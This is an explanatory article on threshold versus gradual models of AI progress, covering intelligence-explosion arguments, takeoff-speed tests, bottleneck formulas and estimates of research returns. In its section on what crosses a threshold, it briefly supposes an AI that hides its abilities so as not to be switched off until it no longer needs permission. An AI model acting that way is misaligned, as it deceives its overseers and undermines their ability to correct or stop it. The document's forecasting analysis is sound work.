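# Threshold models of AI progress: smooth change before an abrupt break

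## What is a threshold model of AI progress?

In a threshold model of AI progress, change stays gradual until some quantity passes a critical value, and then follows a different, much faster course. The quantity might be the share of AI research that machines do without human help, or the range of tasks that a single system can learn. In a gradual model, AI's capabilities and effects may grow faster every year, but there is no critical value at which the course changes. People who hold these opposing views can have similar expectations for next year even if they expect very different things of the 2030s.

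In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop with people from two camps. Thomas Larsen belongs to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote "AI as Normal Technology"; the pair expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity and the internet did. Over two days Larsen, Kapoor and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for near-term questions on which the camps strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which members of both camps reworked. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

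Its first point of agreement is that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI (artificial general intelligence). Strong AGI here means something like "humans in the cloud": systems that learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, at virtually everything, and do it faster and cheaper. On this view, when weaker AI takes over a task, the people who did it can probably move to another, and the tasks AI cannot yet do hold up the rest of the work. AI research speeds up, but not dramatically. Industries hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust the systems and build new workflows around them. Strong AGI would end this pattern because it would, by definition, be better than people at switching to the next task. Both camps accept that if it arrived within the decade, things would not be normal at all.

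The AI 2027 team qualified their threshold in an endnote, making it a range rather than a single point. They expect AI to stop being normal as it gets closer to strong AGI, and perhaps somewhat before the first such system exists, especially if AI takes a long time to go from top-human performance at most jobs to top-human performance at nearly all jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor signed the same sentence for a different reason. They regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so building it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. For them, "normal before strong AGI" covers the whole foreseeable future, while for the AI Futures Project it covers a period that will more likely than not end within ten years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that people from the AI 2027 side often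 ask them what 2027 will look like, and they answer that it will be pretty much like 2025. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. An uneventful year does little to show which of two such theories is right, and the two groups ended what they wrote together by calling for metrics that could distinguish the two futures before either arrives.

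### What crosses the line

Threshold models differ in what passes the critical value. It may be a feedback loop that becomes self-sustaining, a capability that becomes general, or a system that becomes good enough to replace people outright or to get past the institutions that held it back.

The feedback loop has the longest history. Turing (1950) raised it while answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. He compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early form of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a pile below critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are subcritical and produce, on average, less than one idea in reply to each idea put to them. A few are supercritical and turn one idea into a whole theory. He left open whether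 a machine could be supercritical too, and called the passage a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

Turing gave no figures, but if each idea gives rise to *k* further ideas on average, one idea from outside leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … ideas in all. This sum equals 1/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below 1. The total is 2 at *k* = 0.5, 10 at 0.9, and 100 at 0.99, and once *k* reaches 1 the sum has no limit. A steady rise in *k* can therefore cause an abrupt change in the total. The total does climb steeply just before *k* reaches 1, but someone who watched *k* rise from 0.1 to 0.5 would have seen the total go only from about 1.1 to 2, and might reasonably have expected the slow growth to continue.

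The mathematician John von Neumann reached a similar idea by thinking about machines that build machines. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. Yet living things have descended from much simpler ones. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he proposed that both observations hold, on opposite sides of a critical size. Below that size, an automaton can build only things simpler than itself, while above it synthesis "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists this passage as a precursor of later AI arguments. Von Neumann guessed that the minimum was millions of elementary parts, and admitted that the claim would stay vague until someone defined complexity properly. According to the Binghamton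 University lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he thought self-copying alone was trivial, since crystals do it, and wanted to find the minimum complexity for evolution by natural selection. Progress above the threshold can still be slow if each generation takes long enough or adds little enough. Life on Earth passed the threshold billions of years ago and took most of the time since then to produce anything with a brain.

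The statistician I. J. Good applied the loop to AI. In 1959, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he wrote that once a machine is "good enough" people can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen, which depends on how much each round of improvement yields and how long it takes. The argument also works for a machine that surpasses people only at designing machines, which is why the AI Futures Project puts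 its threshold at the full automation of AI research, the point at which no human task limits the pace.

A generality threshold needs no loop. AI systems master one domain at a time for years, until one of them becomes able to master new domains in general. The best-known advocate of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has argued since at least 2008 that human-like AI would arrive suddenly. His main example is the human brain, which natural selection shaped for chipping flint and outwitting other humans, and which turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. The blogger Scott Alexander, later a co-author of "AI 2027", explains the view in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). The language model GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. On this view, developers may keep making hundredfold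 increases, with a modest gain most times, "and one time it will conquer the world".

A third kind of threshold depends on the relation between AI and the people around it. In the joint essay's account of strong AGI, the machine's ability may rise steadily, but its effect changes once people have no task left to move to. Institutions can produce the same pattern. Alexander reports Yudkowsky's argument that AI could end the world before ordinary buyers can get self-driving cars, because only the cars need government approval. An AI that expected people to switch it off might also hide its ability until it no longer needed their permission. In both cases, years of progress would barely show up in economic statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI would overcome these barriers this way. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so improving its design can't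 remove them.

One event can cross more than one of these thresholds. For example, full automation of AI research would replace a group of people and close a feedback loop at once.

### Jumps, kinks and smooth curves

A jump is a sudden change in a quantity's level, and a kink is a sudden change in its rate of growth. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every year. If a new method multiplies it by eight overnight and it then goes back to doubling every year, it has jumped by three years of ordinary progress. If instead it starts doubling every month, with no overnight change in level, the curve has a kink. Nobody would notice anything that day, but a year later the measure would be 4,096 times its old value instead of twice. AI 2027 predicts something close to a kink, with continuous progress that accelerates dramatically when AI fully automates AI research. Yudkowsky's picture of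 a system that suddenly "gets it" across all domains is closer to a jump.

Smooth progress can still feel abrupt to the people living through it. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, while researchers can measure it only vaguely. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper about a benchmark in a third-tier journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes.

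Progress that follows a smooth rule can also look like an abrupt break to an outside observer. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes a "speed explosion", which he distinguishes from Good's intelligence explosion because either could happen without the other. He quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of work as the workers experience them. Once AIs of human ability do the work, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, so an outside observer would see all the doublings happen within four years, even though the AIs experience each one as two years of work. Chalmers points out that physical limits would stop the process at some point, and Yudkowsky later gave up the estimate.

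### A break in capability or a break in the economy?

Researchers use "takeoff" for the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and call it fast or slow according to how long it takes and what comes before it. The speed also depends on what is being measured. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI improves from how fast its impact on the world grows. Tom Davidson's fuller report for Open Philanthropy measures capability. Davidson asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Tasks that AI could automate count even if people still do them.

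The most widely used test is based on economic growth. It comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who took over the gradualist side of the argument from the economist Robin Hanson. He defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. World output now grows at a little under 3% a year, doubling roughly every 25 years, so even a "slow" takeoff involves faster world growth than any living person has seen. Christiano expects this intermediate stage because he thinks that before anyone builds a transformative machine, someone can usually build a somewhat worse one that is already very valuable. Although he argues for the gradualist side, Alexander reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one in three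 chance.

The test is exact, but it can classify a takeoff as fast even when the technology's progress has had no abrupt break. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not, and the AI part grows faster until it dominates. In an invented example, the ordinary economy starts at 100 units and grows 3% a year, while the AI part starts at 0.1 units and grows fivefold every year.

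| Year | Ordinary economy | AI part | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 100.1 | |
| 1 | 103 | 0.5 | 103.5 | 3% |
| 2 | 106 | 2.5 | 109 | 5% |
| 3 | 109 | 12.5 | 122 | 12% |
| 4 | 113 | 62.5 | 175 | 44% |
| 5 | 116 | 312.5 | 428 | 145% |

Output rises by three quarters over the first four years, which is less than a doubling, and then more than doubles in the fifth. Christiano's test classes this as a fast takeoff, even though the AI part grew exponentially at a steady rate throughout. If the AI part only triples each year, the test narrowly classes the takeoff as slow. A fast result therefore does not by itself show that AI crossed a threshold. It may only mean that a small sector grew quickly for long enough to become large.

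Christiano's test also can't confirm a slow takeoff until late, because output must first double within four years. He makes a related prediction that could be checked earlier, that output will double over eight years, growing about 9% a year, before it doubles over any two-year period.

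## Why might automating most of AI research change little until the last tasks are automated?

The AI Futures Project puts its threshold at the full automation of AI research. The simplest reason to expect a break there is a bottleneck, where a few slow human tasks limit the speed of the whole project. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. AI takes over tasks that used to fill 90 of those days and does them ten times as fast, in 9 days. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the project takes 19 days and research runs 5.3 times as fast as before. If the AI is instead a thousand times as fast as people, its part takes about two hours, but the project still takes just over 10 days. Making the AI a hundred times faster therefore less than doubles the pace of research.

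In general, if AI does a share *f* of the work and is *s* times as fast as people at it, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

where 1 − *f* is the time people still need and *f*/*s* is the time AI needs, both as fractions of the original time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a program that must run in sequence limits the gain from adding processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to work with AI assistance, where the novel part of a job is the part that doesn't speed up.

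| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times as fast as people | AI 1,000 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

If AI is *s* times as fast as people and people still do a share *u* of the work, automating that share multiplies the pace of research by 1 + *u*(*s* − 1). Automating the last 1% of the work therefore raises the pace by only 9% when AI is ten times as fast as people, but multiplies it by 11 when AI is a thousand times as fast. The size of the break depends on how much faster than people AI has become at the tasks it already does by the time the last task is automated. A longer wait makes the break bigger, because AI keeps getting faster at those other tasks in the meantime.

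### Can more of one task make up for less of another?

The formula assumes that the list of tasks is fixed, that every task is indispensable, and that people keep doing the same tasks. None of these assumptions holds exactly in real research. People with faster computers tend to take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner, which computer scientists call Gustafson's law. A laboratory whose AI writes code a thousand times faster may likewise try experiments it would never have attempted, and so gain more than the formula predicts.

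Economists describe how far tasks can stand in for each other with an elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of the others leaves total output finite. If σ is 1 or more, enough progress on some tasks can make up for a standstill on the rest. With this elasticity the formula becomes

speed-up = [(1 − *f*) + *f* · *s*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

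At σ = ½ both exponents equal −1 and this is exactly Amdahl's law, which is therefore one case among many.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies a production function of this kind to goods and then to new ideas. In their model, when σ is below 1, growth explodes only if machines take over all the tasks, because otherwise the scarce human input limits growth. When σ equals 1, automating a large enough share of tasks is sufficient. For example, growth can then explode with half the tasks automated in both goods and research, provided new ideas raise output strongly enough.

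They also worked through a case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Automation approaches 100% without reaching it, and the economy settles into steady exponential growth with no break. This happens because people whose tasks are automated move to the remaining ones, so the number of researchers per remaining task keeps rising.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same model to AI research, with computing power in place of capital. If *x* is the amount of AI research labour as a multiple of the human workforce, his formula at σ = ½ reduces to 1/((1 − *f*)² + *f*²/*x*). The human term, (1 − *f*)², is squared because people do a smaller share of the tasks and more of them work on each one. The next table compares the earlier version, with AI 1,000 times as fast as people, with Tadepalli's,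 in which people move to the remaining tasks and AI supplies 1,000 times their labour.

| Share AI can do | σ = 0.3, people stay | σ = 0.5, people stay | σ = 1, people stay | σ = 0.3, people move | σ = 0.5, people move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 32 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 9.9 | 501 | 27 | 93 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 91 | 933 | 614 | 926 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,001 |

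If tasks are strong complements (σ = 0.3) and people don't switch tasks, automating the last 1% of tasks multiplies the pace of research by almost 140. If people can switch, it multiplies the pace by 1.6, and at σ = 0.5 it adds only 8%. In Tadepalli's model, the human bottleneck disappears before full automation, once AI can do a share *x*/(1 + *x*) of the tasks, which is 99.9% here. Beyond that point, AI labour is spread so thinly that people are more useful if they return to helping with tasks that AI can also do.

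Much of the abruptness therefore depends on whether a hundred researchers can do one researcher's remaining task a hundred times as fast, and often they can't. Brooks's law, from software engineering, holds that communication overhead grows with the square of a team's size. The tasks that stay human may also be hard to divide among many people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

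Tadepalli also shows that progress depends on both the range of tasks AI can do and how efficiently it does them. If AI becomes able to do more tasks but no more efficient at them, a fixed stock of computers has to be spread across more tasks. If it becomes more efficient but can't do more tasks, the tasks that only people can do limit progress. His model never reaches full automation, yet progress in it can still accelerate without limit if the human-only share shrinks fast enough and efficiency rises fast enough. This counts against treating 100% automation as a necessary threshold. Aghion and colleagues got steady growth from near-complete automation because they set the pace of automation outside the model, whereas in Tadepalli's model better AI speeds up automation.

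Bottlenecks other than human labour can also limit the speed of research. Suppose 5% of a project's original time goes on waiting for experiments that run no faster than before. If AI does 94% of the work a thousand times as fast and people still do the last 1%, research runs about 16 times as fast. Automating that last 1% raises the figure only to about 20, so there is no abrupt jump. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), made a first estimate of how well research labour can replace computing power, using data on four AI firms from 2014 to 2024. Their estimate depended heavily on whether progress needs experiments at the scale of the largest models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds data and training compute to the possible bottlenecks.

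Nobody has a good estimate of σ for the tasks inside AI research, though Tadepalli uses 0.61. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) list hard-to-automate tasks among the frictions that could slow an intelligence explosion. They say data are lacking on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how strongly those tasks would constrain progress.

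### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the last human task

Christiano doubts that automating the last tasks will cause an abrupt jump. He argued in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" that just before people leave a process, they will be "modestly improving output" rather than acting as a sharp bottleneck that suddenly disappears. Yudkowsky (2021) replied that this had little to do with his own view, and that it poorly described how automobiles replaced horses or how AI overtook people at Go.

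The formula doesn't support Christiano as it stands. If AI is a thousand times as fast as people at 99% of the work and can't do the rest at all, people's tasks take up 91% of the project's time, making them a severe bottleneck. But Christiano rejects the assumption that AI can't do the rest at all, because he expects it to be mediocre at a task before it is good at it. Suppose AI could do the last 1% at half of human speed. Research would then run 48 times as fast as it used to without people, and 91 times as fast with them. At nine-tenths of human speed, the figures are 83 and 91, so people make only a modest contribution, which disappears once AI matches their speed.

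Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the same result for the whole economy. Firms hand a task to machines when machines and people cost the same, so the switch by itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people do. In the example, the research speed-up goes from 91-fold to 167-fold once AI is twice as fast as people at the last 1%, and to about 500-fold once it is ten times as fast. The handover therefore produces a kink in the speed-up rather than a jump, but it will feel like a jump if AI goes from human speed to ten times human speed in a week.

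Yudkowsky's examples bear on how long that takes. Go is a single task, with no remaining human work to slow progress, so the bottleneck formula explains little about it. The example is relevant because of how quickly programs passed through the human range. If AI passes through that range quickly on the last research task, Christiano could be right about the moment of handover but wrong about the months around it.

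Christiano's position is much stronger if people can move freely between tasks. He described total progress as the sum of human output and AI output, with the AI part growing faster, so that AI overtakes people when it is "roughly as fast as the humans". A sum implies that each can do the other's work. Output in Tadepalli's model becomes such a sum once AI can do the share *x*/(1 + *x*), when people supply one part in 1,001. The two men's disagreement over the last task is therefore partly about whether the work of human and AI researchers adds together or each must wait for the other.

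Yudkowsky asked whether AI research has sped up if AI speeds up every part of it except the journal editors who approve the papers. Christiano answered that he meant overall output, with whatever bottlenecks exist in practice, and that his forecast of a doubled pace would be wrong if a human gatekeeper were always the main bottleneck. He does think a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. The formula produces such a jump. If rules limit AI to half of the work while it goes from ten to a thousand times human speed, the overall speed-up rises only from 1.8 to 2.0, then jumps to 1,000 once the rules end.

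### What the bottleneck predicts before the last task falls

Progress can look normal for a long time under a bottleneck model, but the model still makes definite predictions. If people stay at their old tasks and σ is ½, research cannot run twice as fast until AI does half of the work, or five times as fast until AI does 80%. If people move to the tasks AI can't yet do, AI needs to do only about 29% of the work for research to run twice as fast. Chan and colleagues say Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. At that share, research could speed up by a factor of at most about 1.35 if people stay and 1.8 if they move. If a company reported a fivefold speed-up at that level of automation, or automated 95% of its research and found no speed-up anywhere, that would refute this version of the model.

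In the formula, *f* is the fraction of working time that the automated tasks took up before they were automated. The share of today's code or experiments that comes from AI is a different measure and can be much higher than *f*, because AI makes some tasks so quick that a laboratory does far more of them.

Early speed-ups are also a poor guide to how abrupt the end will be. At 50% automation, research speeds up 1.8 times if AI does the automated tasks ten times as fast as people, and 2.0 times if it does them a thousand times as fast. No real measurement of research progress could distinguish these two cases. At 99% automation, the speed-ups are 9 and 91. Measuring *s* directly, by timing AI and people on tasks that AI already does, would be a better way to find out early whether an abrupt change lies ahead.

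The warning may also be short in calendar time. If AI works a thousand times as fast as people, research that once took a year takes six months at 50% automation, about five weeks at 90% and four days at 99%. If some of that research goes into automating the remaining tasks, the later stages pass much faster than the earlier ones. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) treat full automation as a possible critical threshold but expect progress to speed up before it is reached. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates how long it will take to go from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks. Even with no discontinuity, he gives about a 15% chance that it takes less than a year and about a 60% chance that it takes less than five.

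### Why output could still look normal

A tenfold speed-up inside AI companies may not show up in economic statistics, because the wider economy has its own bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti calculate the effect of making machines infinitely productive at one part of the economy while everything else stays the same. GDP is multiplied by (1/(1 − *c*))^(σ/(1−σ)), where *c* is that part's share of GDP and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less if tasks are stronger complements. For cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP, the gain is 18% at σ = 0.3 and 50% at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.75, output more than triples, so the conclusion depends heavily on σ, whose value nobody knows well.

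They then simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas speed up automation. When they fit the model to the US private business sector, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. They run this version with three endings. In the first, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. In the second, 3% of tasks stay human permanently and growth falls back to a low rate. In the third, an intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The three paths are "indistinguishable for the next 75 years". This is one of the clearest threshold models in economics, although the economists' aim is to explain why AI's effects should be slow.

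In their other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This acceleration would be visible in the data from the start. The choice between the versions depends on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. They estimate that machines in the private business sector improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation were half of what ChatGPT reported, that lower bound would fall to 0.1.

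Yudkowsky expects normal output for a different reason. He thinks the need for government approval holds back ordinary uses of AI. In 2021 he mainly expected economic growth of around 5% a year and then the end of the world, with no stage in between that an economist could measure. The bottleneck model is easier to test because it implies that research speeds up measurably even while GDP growth does not.

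### The parallel with wages

Labour economists have found a similar pattern in wages. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which machines can do every task below some level of complexity, and that level rises over time. In the model, automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, which makes people's work more valuable because their remaining tasks are indispensable. It also lowers wages by crowding the same number of people into fewer tasks, which reduces the value of each extra worker. The productivity effect is stronger at first, so wages rise, but the crowding effect is stronger when few tasks remain, and wages fall.

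In their most striking example, there is ten times as much capital as labour and tasks are strong complements (σ = 0.2). Under their formula, wages rise almost continuously at first, reaching 2.4 times their starting level when machines can do half of the tasks and 6.6 times at 80%. Wages peak shortly after that and then fall by about 85%. At 90% they are down to 1.6 times the starting level, and from 91% onwards they are back where they began, although total output has grown elevenfold.

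The fall comes before full automation, because people lose their scarcity value once machines can do a share *K*/(*K* + *L*) of the tasks, where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. In the example, that share is 10/11. Tadepalli's condition for the end of the human bottleneck in research is the same expression with AI labour in place of capital, and in both models people are valuable for as long as their tasks limit output.

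Investment also affects how suddenly wages fall, because more capital makes labour scarce again. When Korinek and Suh assume full automation within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. When they assume five years, wages collapse after about three. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, wages collapse and then start to recover around year nine. If the tail is thick enough and automation slow enough, wages rise for ever. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that economies are still at the stage where more automation would raise average wages, though it would reduce labour's share of income and could cut pay in some sectors.

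Job counts could be slower still to react, because a job is a bundle of tasks. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), machines replace a job completely only when they can do all of its core tasks. If a job's ten core tasks are a random sample of all tasks, it has a one in a thousand chance of being fully automated when machines can do half of all tasks, a 35% chance when they can do 90%, and a 90% chance when they can do 99%. The jobs that survive may still pay well, even as total labour income collapses.

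## Once AI does all AI research, what decides whether progress explodes?

Automating the last human task can make AI research many times faster, but only once. Whether the pace then keeps rising or falls back depends on two opposing effects: better AI enlarges the research workforce, but each further improvement takes more work to find than the one before.

### The feedback equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let *E* be research effort. Then

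d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *E*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort adds at any one time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one another. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. At β = 1 it adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

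While people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, *E* depends on *A*, because software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Putting *A* in place of *E* gives, with a new constant,

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so it rises as the software improves if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r equals 1, growth continues at a constant percentage rate, and if r is below 1, growth slows down. The ratio r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1.4, doubling the effort multiplies the AI workforce by 2.6. The next doubling takes twice as much effort, so the larger workforce finishes it sooner. At r = 0.8, the workforce grows only 1.7-fold, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

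*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Ord's r and the ratio λ/β both have a critical value of 1, but they are otherwise different. For example, when λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, λ/β is 2 and Ord's r is 1.25.

The assumption that *E* grows in proportion to *A* is safest when *A* measures how efficiently AI runs. If the software instead becomes more capable, modellers have to decide how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to *A*, but call the assumption potentially questionable. Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent.

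A loop that fizzles out could still be very disruptive, because r doesn't determine how fast progress is at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that models use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day. If AI matched expert researchers while using the same number of tokens per task, that would make a workforce of about 20 million, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that AI companies now employ. Suppose that automation multiplies research effort by 1,000, with λ = 0.5 and r = 0.8, and that nothing else limits research. Progress would at first be 32 times as fast as before, and would take about seven weeks to slow to half that speed. In those weeks, the software would improve as much as it would have in three years at the old pace.

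### From a 4.5-month doubling to a singularity

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are Chan and colleagues' averages of estimates from three subfields of AI. The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. The doubling times form a shrinking series with a finite sum, and the equation reaches infinity at a definite time:

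*T* = 1 / ((λ − β) · *g*)

where *g* is the initial growth rate. If software starts at a pace that would double it every 4.5 months, *g* is 0.154 a month and *T* is about 16.7 months. The equation gives the following course.

| Months after full automation | Pace of progress (start = 1) | Software quality (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 26 |
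| 15 | 10 | 380 |
| 16 | 26 | 4,100 |
| 16.7 | infinite | infinite |

Because the pace rises from the first day, the first doubling takes slightly less than four months. If the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, the singularity comes after 19 months. Either way, the pace of progress hasn't doubled by month eight, and most of the acceleration comes near the end.

None of these researchers expects infinite progress. Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where the equation stops describing reality, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Li and colleagues agree and say their figures are "not empirical forecasts". They recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population and dated its singularity to Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed without the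 population becoming infinite.

Such a curve can still be accurate up to some limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software could become between a million and 10 million billion times more efficient before reaching effective limits. In the worked example, the software passes both levels in the last three days, so the choice of limit makes almost no difference to the date. But by the time the software is a million times more efficient than at the start, its efficiency has to double every 15 hours, and something else would probably have slowed it before then.

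### Is r above 1?

The most widely cited estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), by two researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. For each of three subfields, they compared growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with estimates of how fast software had become more efficient. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

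Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that paper counts in one field leave out ideas that came from another, such as a computer vision technique adopted in language models. They also call it unrealistic that such estimates put λ above 1. At λ = 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although they would presumably get in each other's way. The hope is that the ratio of the two exponents is about right even if the data can't be used to estimate either one reliably. But the ratio alone doesn't determine the date of the singularity. If λ and β were both half as large, r would stay the same, but the singularity in the worked example would come after 33 months instead of 17.

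Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew quickly throughout the period these estimates cover. Some software improvements only help on very large computers, so r could be lower once computing power stops growing. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without relying on paper counts. Between late 2022 and 2025, the software behind language models became about three times as efficient each year, while OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power 3.7-fold. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research input, r comes out just under 1. The estimates need a further, larger correction for an explosion driven by software alone, because only the labour part of research input would then grow. If the elasticity of substitution between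 labour and computing power is 1, this cuts the effective value of r by a factor of three, and the estimates from paper counts fall to between 0.4 and 0.6.

Tadepalli used newer data to test his model, in which progress accelerates only if two returns are both above 1. Efficiency returns, which work like r, measure how many times the AI labour from a fixed stock of computers doubles when cumulative research doubles. Capability returns measure how many times the same doubling of research doubles the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research. AI raises this limit by learning to do more of those tasks.

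To estimate the efficiency returns, he divided the growth rate of AI efficiency (0.92 a year in natural logarithms) by that of research staff (0.86), which gives 1.07. To estimate the capability returns, he used time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. He combined the growth in time horizons with the spread of task lengths in the same tests and found that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still requires humans. After removing the part of this growth that came from larger computers, he got capability returns of 3.45.

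Tadepalli then drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times, from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of draws and capability returns in 85%, so he concludes that efficiency is "on the knife-edge" and the more likely bottleneck. Learning the true rate of efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all five other inputs together.

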